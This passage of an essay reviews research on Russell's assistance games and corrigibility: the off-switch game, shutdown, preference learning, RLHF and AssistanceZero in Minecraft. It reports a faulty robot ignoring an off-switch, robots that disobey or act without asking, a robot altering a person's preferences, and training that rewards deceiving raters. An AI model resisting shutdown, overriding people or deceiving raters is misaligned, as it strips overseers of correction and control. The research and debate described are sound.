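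*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error has a similar effect. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, so that the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead. To the faulty robot, the risky action always appears to be worth at least 2, so nothing a person tells it about θ can change its choice. In 5% of all cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. Over all cases, this is an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the person can gain on average from the other cases combined.

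Adding an off-switch does not help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. If engineers hard-code the robot to obey, the person can get an average of 0.9, but only if the robot cannot avoid the situations in which the switch works. The proof for the off-switch game requires the robot's whole prior and reward model to be right. Carey therefore argues for machines that obey a shutdown command under much weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified component works.

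*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), which Russell co-wrote, studies a robot that receives a series of orders and uses them to estimate what a person cares about. The paper proves that if the person is not perfectly rational, the best robot will sometimes disobey and will serve the person better by doing so. In simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed an order only when the order was the best choice. Yudkowsky worries about much the same process, but here it is an advantage because the robot's model of the person is correct.

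They then gave the robot incorrect models. A robot whose model omitted some of the things the person cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that followed every order. A robot whose model included irrelevant things obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that followed every order. They suggest having the robot obey its first few orders while it checks whether its model can account for them, and keep obeying if the model can't. They advise erring on the side of obedience for now.

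### When the robot and the person know different things

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, again including Russell, dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) and found that a robot can have good reason not to defer even to a perfectly rational person.

In one of their examples, an AI assistant has some code that will delete files on a person's computer. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

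| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a person with version 1.0 should always refuse, since running unknown code is worth −1 on average. A person with version 2.0 should always agree, for an average of 2. Always asking is worth 1 overall. The assistant does better, averaging 7/4, if it runs legacy code without asking and asks about modern code.

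The assistant could solve this problem by telling the person which type of code it has. The person could then make the right choice every time, for an average of 2. This works because the assistant can tell the person everything it knows. However, Garber and colleagues prove that when communication is limited, allowing more of it can make the assistant defer less. Giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can have the same effect. Their model still assumes that asking has no downside and that there is only one decision.

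### Objections to the robot's reasoning

Neth questions whether a real machine would reason as the proof requires. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer to avoid information, because evidence can mislead. Even a machine that maximises expected utility can have reason to refuse free information if it thinks it might update its beliefs incorrectly. A sensible machine would allow for such errors, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general.

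A machine that does value information may still not defer. Alice may lie or deceive herself about what she wants, or Rob may mishear her. In the second row of the table, a 2% chance of a misleading answer makes deferring worth slightly less than booking. Rob would be willing to listen to Alice before deciding, but he would book regardless of her answer.

This may be the right thing to do if Rob's prior is reasonable. But Neth points out that writing down the right prior over human preferences is presumably as hard as writing down the right reward function, the difficulty Russell set out to avoid. Russell had answered a similar complaint in his exchange with Yudkowsky. He said that nobody can guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, but people can write down a method for finding it and prove the method correct. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning preferences is probably far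 simpler than the preferences themselves, but he denied that anyone has such a rule, or that a wrong one would make a machine easier to switch off. The analogy with square roots seems too optimistic, because mathematicians can check a square root by multiplying it by itself, but they have no comparable way to check a machine's conclusions about what somebody wants.

### What "provably beneficial" has been shown to mean

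For the simple cases in his 2017 essay, Russell took "provably beneficial" to mean that a person can expect a higher reward with the robot than without it, whatever that person's reward function is. The off-switch game gives a slightly weaker guarantee. If the robot defers and the person makes no mistakes, the person receives max(U, 0), which is never less than the 0 they would get if the robot were off. This holds for every possible U, not just on average over the robot's beliefs.

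Russell has since described a more general result, that a robot which solves an assistance game has non-negative value to people. This depends on assumptions about the "support" and "bias" of the robot's prior, which roughly must give some probability to people's actual preferences and not lean too far in the wrong direction. Solving the game is also demanding. The method in the 2016 paper finds the best pair of strategies for the robot and the human together, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both players to follow such a plan is "clearly infeasible in reality". Non-negative value can also mean no benefit, and a good average can still include some very bad outcomes.

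Neth sees a dilemma for the whole programme. Strong assumptions allow interesting proofs, but about machines that people may never build. Weak assumptions cover more machines, but little can be proved from them. Neth leaves open the possibility that assumptions in between might work.

Russell also cites a result that a robot that doesn't know whether people care about some feature of the world will generally leave it alone, which he calls "minimally invasive" behaviour. Even a robot that knows nothing about people's preferences will take actions that give them more options. Uncertainty alone would not make a robot this careful. If it thought a change was equally likely to please or annoy people by the same amount, the change's expected value would be zero and the robot would have no reason to avoid it. It needs some reason to favour the world as it is, and one good reason is that people have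 already arranged much of it to suit themselves.

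## Learning preferences from human behaviour

Under Russell's third principle, a machine learns people's preferences from their behaviour. The basic technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which he proposed in 1998. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting from behaviour and looking for a reward function that would explain it. In his 2017 essay, Russell imagines a household robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning and learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances.

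A robot that has learned what the owner wants can find its own way to achieve it. If it only copied the owner's movements, those movements would be useless in a kitchen where the kettle was somewhere else.

Russell makes two corrections to this scheme. First, the robot's objective should be to maximize the owner's reward, so that it uses what it learns about coffee only to serve the owner. A robot that adopted the inferred reward function as its own would try to get coffee for itself.

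Russell also thinks that watching is a poor way to learn. An owner who makes coffee as efficiently as possible never shows the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hotplate too long. It would be better for the owner to explain these things, and for the robot to ask what the button with the steam symbol does and make a few undrinkable cups under guidance. Assistance games allow for this because the person can choose actions that will teach the robot something.

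Russell expects there to be plenty of evidence about human preferences, because people have long written about and filmed one another. He also expects companies to want robots that understand these preferences, since nobody would buy another robot after a badly designed one cooked a family's cat for dinner.

### The losing chess player

People's actions don't always reflect their preferences. In *If We Succeed*, Russell considers a chess player who loses after making a move that led to a forced defeat. A machine that assumed people were perfectly rational might well conclude that the player preferred to lose.

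Russell traces such mistakes partly to the limits of human computation. People can't compare every possible course of action, so they commit to a large task, such as writing an essay, then choose a smaller one, such as writing the introduction, and then choose the words. A machine has to know which task someone is doing to make sense of their actions. Otherwise, if a writer spends a morning on an introduction and then deletes it, the machine might conclude that the writer wanted that result.

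Researchers usually allow for mistakes with a model of noisy choice, often called Boltzmann rationality:

P(a) ∝ exp(βU(a))

Here U(a) is the utility of option *a*, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best. If option A is worth 2, option B is worth 1 and β is 1, the person picks A with probability e² / (e² + e) ≈ 0.73. But the machine sees only the 73%, and other combinations explain it equally well:

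| Utility of A | Utility of B | β | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 73% |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 73% |

Doubling the utilities is harmless if the machine serves only one person, because it just changes the units. A negative β is far more serious, because it describes someone who prefers B but tends to choose against their own wishes, and a machine using this model would give them B.

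The model also treats mistakes as random. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that people err systematically. For example, the wording of a choice sways them, and they misjudge very high and very low probabilities. Suppose someone wants to give up chocolate but buys a bar at the till on eight visits out of ten. With β = 1, the model implies that they value the bar at ln 4 ≈ 1.4 more than going without. Further visits with the same pattern would only increase the machine's confidence in this estimate.

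### What behaviour cannot settle

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that the ambiguity in the table is general. They describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. So even a machine that could predict everything a person would ever do could not work out from those predictions alone what the person wanted.

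Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Three useless explanations come out close to the shortest possible:

- The person is perfectly rational, and wants to do exactly what they do.
- The person is perfectly anti-rational, and wants to avoid exactly what they do.
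- The person wants nothing, and would behave this way regardless.

Each of these needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to include the size of every bias, such as how much more an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate than what they will pay for wine. They show that reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the length of any explanation about the same, so we cannot use simplicity to tell a person's preferences from their exact opposite.

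They illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, and Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be judging by the cards, which make it unlikely that Bob can beat her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be judging by his confidence. The two aims are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. Someone who could inspect her reasoning could tell which aim she had, but only if they already knew which parts of it represented the cards and which represented Bob.

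Armstrong and Mindermann think that inferring preferences from behaviour also requires "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Observation alone cannot supply these, but modest ones can help a great deal. Assuming that β is positive removes the last row of the table, and assuming that chess players usually want to win explains the lost game. People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share such assumptions.

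The result therefore shows that Russell's principle about behaviour is incomplete, since a designer has to add something that behaviour does not contain. It does not rule out machines learning preferences. Russell's answer is that machines will need much better models of human thinking. That seems right, but psychologists who build such models also have to decide which choices to count as mistakes.

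### People who disagree, and people who lie

The units of utility start to matter when a machine serves several people. If it adds up everyone's utilities, it may favour whoever chooses most consistently, because it cannot distinguish strong preferences from reliable choosing.

People also have a reason to mislead such a machine. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020), which Russell co-wrote, studies a robot that watches several people and then acts for all of them. In one simulation, a person did best by behaving honestly when the other person's aims overlapped with their own, and by misrepresenting their preferences when the other person cared about entirely different things.

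Voting theory suggests that a clever rule will not remove this problem. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to the case where people's actions in front of the robot matter much less than what the robot does afterwards. Ideally, each person would have a strategy that was best whatever the others did. A deterministic rule achieves this only if it limits the robot to two possible outcomes or lets one person decide.

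People have less reason to lie about their preferences if lying means giving up something they want. Suppose a robot lets each member of a household choose dinner in turn during a trial period, then cooks one final meal based on everyone's apparent favourites. One person values curry at 10, pizza at 9 and salad at 0, and thinks that only pizza can beat salad in the final choice. To pass as a pizza lover, they must choose pizza on about half their turns, losing 1 each time. The lie can gain them at most 9, so it isn't worthwhile if they have more than 18 turns. Fickinger and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. But a real robot would go on cooking for years after the trial, and the liar would gain every evening.

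Honest people's choices can also mislead a robot, because someone who always picks their favourite never reveals how much they care about it. The robot may then satisfy two people's slight preference even if a third person is much worse off. Russell offers no solution. In 2017 he called conflicting preferences a problem for social scientists as well as engineers, and in 2022 he still listed them among the open questions.

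### Malicious preferences

Some people want others to suffer, and Russell accepts that a robot must somehow filter out such preferences. In the 2017 essay, he tentatively suggests using a version of Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. He argues that a reward function that gives no weight, or negative weight, to other people's well-being fails this test because nobody would get much reward if everyone had one.

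The suggestion is an incomplete sketch. Someone who cares about their own group and despises another gives some weight to other people's well-being, so they might pass its test. It also adds a moral rule that the robot does not learn from behaviour. Russell hoped to avoid imposing one culture's values, but he would have to defend this rule against people who reject it. His 2022 essay again lists evil preferences as an unsolved problem.

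### Preferences that change

Babies don't have the preferences of adults. Russell suggests that people acquire many of their preferences by something like inverse reinforcement learning, absorbing those that would explain the behaviour of people around them. He finds it hard to see how changing one's preferences could be rational, since a person who does so becomes less likely to act on their current ones. He leaves open whether a machine should serve a person's preferences in 2022, their preferences in 2035, or some average of the two.

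He also worries that a machine might gradually change people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy, as he believes social-media algorithms already do. His 2017 remedy is a robot that maximises the person's *original* reward function, but a robot that held to a child's original preferences would serve the adult poorly.

The remedy also depends on the robot being sure that the original preferences are the ones that count. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a small doubt about this can lead the robot to alter the person. To illustrate their argument with invented numbers, suppose that leaving a person alone is worth 10. Turning them into someone who is delighted by something trivial is worth 100 if their new preferences count and 8 if only the old ones do. If the robot gives the new preferences a 5% chance of counting, altering the person has an expected value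 of 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 8 = 12.6, so the robot does it. If the person is also irrational, the robot has a further reason to override them, because it could satisfy even their original preferences better than they do.

### Are preferences the right target?

Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor, in their chapter of the same volume as Russell's, argue that even if machines could overcome all these difficulties and learn exactly what everyone prefers, this would not be enough. In a passage that Symons quotes, they write that observing people may reveal preferences but "will not indicate what is right, good, just, or appropriate". A machine that learned from a slave-owning society would learn that many of its members preferred to own slaves. According to Massaguer Gómez, Wallach and Vallor propose combining value alignment with machines that embody virtues.

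Russell's broad notion of preference answers part of this. Someone who compares two films of possible futures may reject one because it is unjust, so their moral convictions are among their preferences. The slaves' preferences count too, and they would weigh heavily against slavery. But how heavily depends on the rule for combining people's preferences, which nobody can infer from their behaviour. Russell concedes much the same point with his Kantian filter, which needs at least some moral judgements that come from outside the preferences themselves.

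Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values, often on the spot and differently in different contexts. A person who chooses a cheap hotel may be saving for a child's education or may disapprove of luxury, and the choice alone does not show which. The researchers propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone affected negotiate and agree on these standards. One advantage is that people often agree on how a doctor or a clerk should behave even when they disagree about what matters in life. People would still bring their differing preferences to the negotiation, so conflict would remain.

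More fundamentally, people may not have utility functions at all. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If he was right, the "true utility function" that a machine in an assistance game tries to estimate does not exist. Spizzirri credits Russell with improving on fixed objectives, but points out that Russell's machine is uncertain only about which utility function a person has and cannot consider the possibility that the person has none.

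In Russell's thought experiment, a viewer who watches films of two possible lives and cannot rank them can only call them equally good. But suppose the choice is between life as a judge and life as a musician. If the two were equally good, an extra £100 a year for the judge would be enough to make that life preferable. Many people would still be unable to choose, so "equally good" seems to be the wrong description. The noisy-choice model cannot represent this inability to rank. Someone who wavered and picked each career half the time would look indifferent, and a machine that relied on the model would favour the judge's career because of the extra £100.

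Berlin's view remains disputed, and it poses less of a problem for everyday help than for grand plans. A machine can learn how someone likes their coffee without knowing how they weigh liberty against equality. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention ways of representing incomplete preferences, such as giving an option a range of utilities instead of a single number. Spizzirri replies that the machine must still act, so it has to weigh the values, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person. Asking suits Russell's approach, but his machine would treat the answer as information about an existing ranking, even though the person may not have had one until asked.

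### Training from human feedback

Developers already use people's choices to train language models on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that predicts which answer people will prefer, usually with the noisy-choice formula. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Learning the objective from human choices resembles Russell's proposal, but the second stage follows the standard model, because the system optimises the learned objective as if it were fixed.

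This procedure can make raters who disagree look as if they agree. Suppose 70% of raters prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones. With β = 1, the reward model gives short answers a score about 0.85 higher (the natural logarithm of 70/30), as if everyone had the same mild preference. A language model that maximised this score would give everyone short answers, and asking users which they wanted would not raise its score.

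Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) add in *AssistanceZero* that raters can be fooled, so training can reward deception, and that rating one reply at a time discourages clarifying questions. Developers collect new feedback and retrain, which helps, but Spizzirri notes that the target stays fixed between rounds.

### An assistance game in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues, who include Russell, tried the alternative, an assistance game, in Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. A person builds a house from a plan, and an AI assistant can see what the person does but not the plan. Both gain a point whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point for every mistake. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20.

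A widely used reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next moves, and a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses those predictions to plan. In tests with a simulated person, the best version of the widely used algorithm built 7% of the house and AssistanceZero built 27%.

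Training requires a simulated person and, as with the losing chess player, the simulation has to account for imperfect rationality. Simulated people who were rational or nearly so built far too fast, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Assistants trained with these simulated people performed worst. The best simulated people combined planning with imitation of recorded play, though the researchers had only 18 recorded sessions from five people.

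They then compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained more like today's commercial ones. One predicts what the person will do next, as code-completion tools do, and the other also imitates a human helper:

| Assistant | Actions by the simulated person | Share of house built by assistant | Share of house completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | 90.0% |
| Predicts the person's actions | 240 | 2.3% | 89.8% |
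| Also imitates a human helper | 241 | 2.9% | 90.4% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 92.6% |

Sixteen real people also built a house alone and with each of three helpers. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the assistant that imitated a human helper at 1.7, and an expert human at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it would remove others like them.

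This is good evidence that assistance games can work with an enormous number of possible goals, which many researchers had doubted. It is weaker evidence that they beat current practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not test an assistant with the full training from human feedback, which they found hard to apply to the game. The task also avoids most of the problems above, since each player has one definite plan, nobody disagrees about it, and the score is a count of blocks. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having one model play a user with a hidden task while another judges whether the assistant completed it. The judging model would then need a correct standard for success.

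### Instructions as evidence

Developers have also moved towards part of Russell's view through written specifications for their models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. OpenAI reorganised it on 29 October 2026 and explained the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Under the new version, models should serve what people value and treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of it. Russell likewise counts commands as evidence of preferences, so a robot told to fetch coffee would not disregard people's other preferences to get it.

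The reason for deferring is different, however. A machine in an assistance game defers because it expects to learn from the person's decision. The Model Spec gives its guidance in words, and makes a model's service to people subject to firm boundaries and human oversight. If training had made a model follow this rule, the model would still defer after becoming certain of the wrong thing, because the rule does not depend on the model having anything left to learn.
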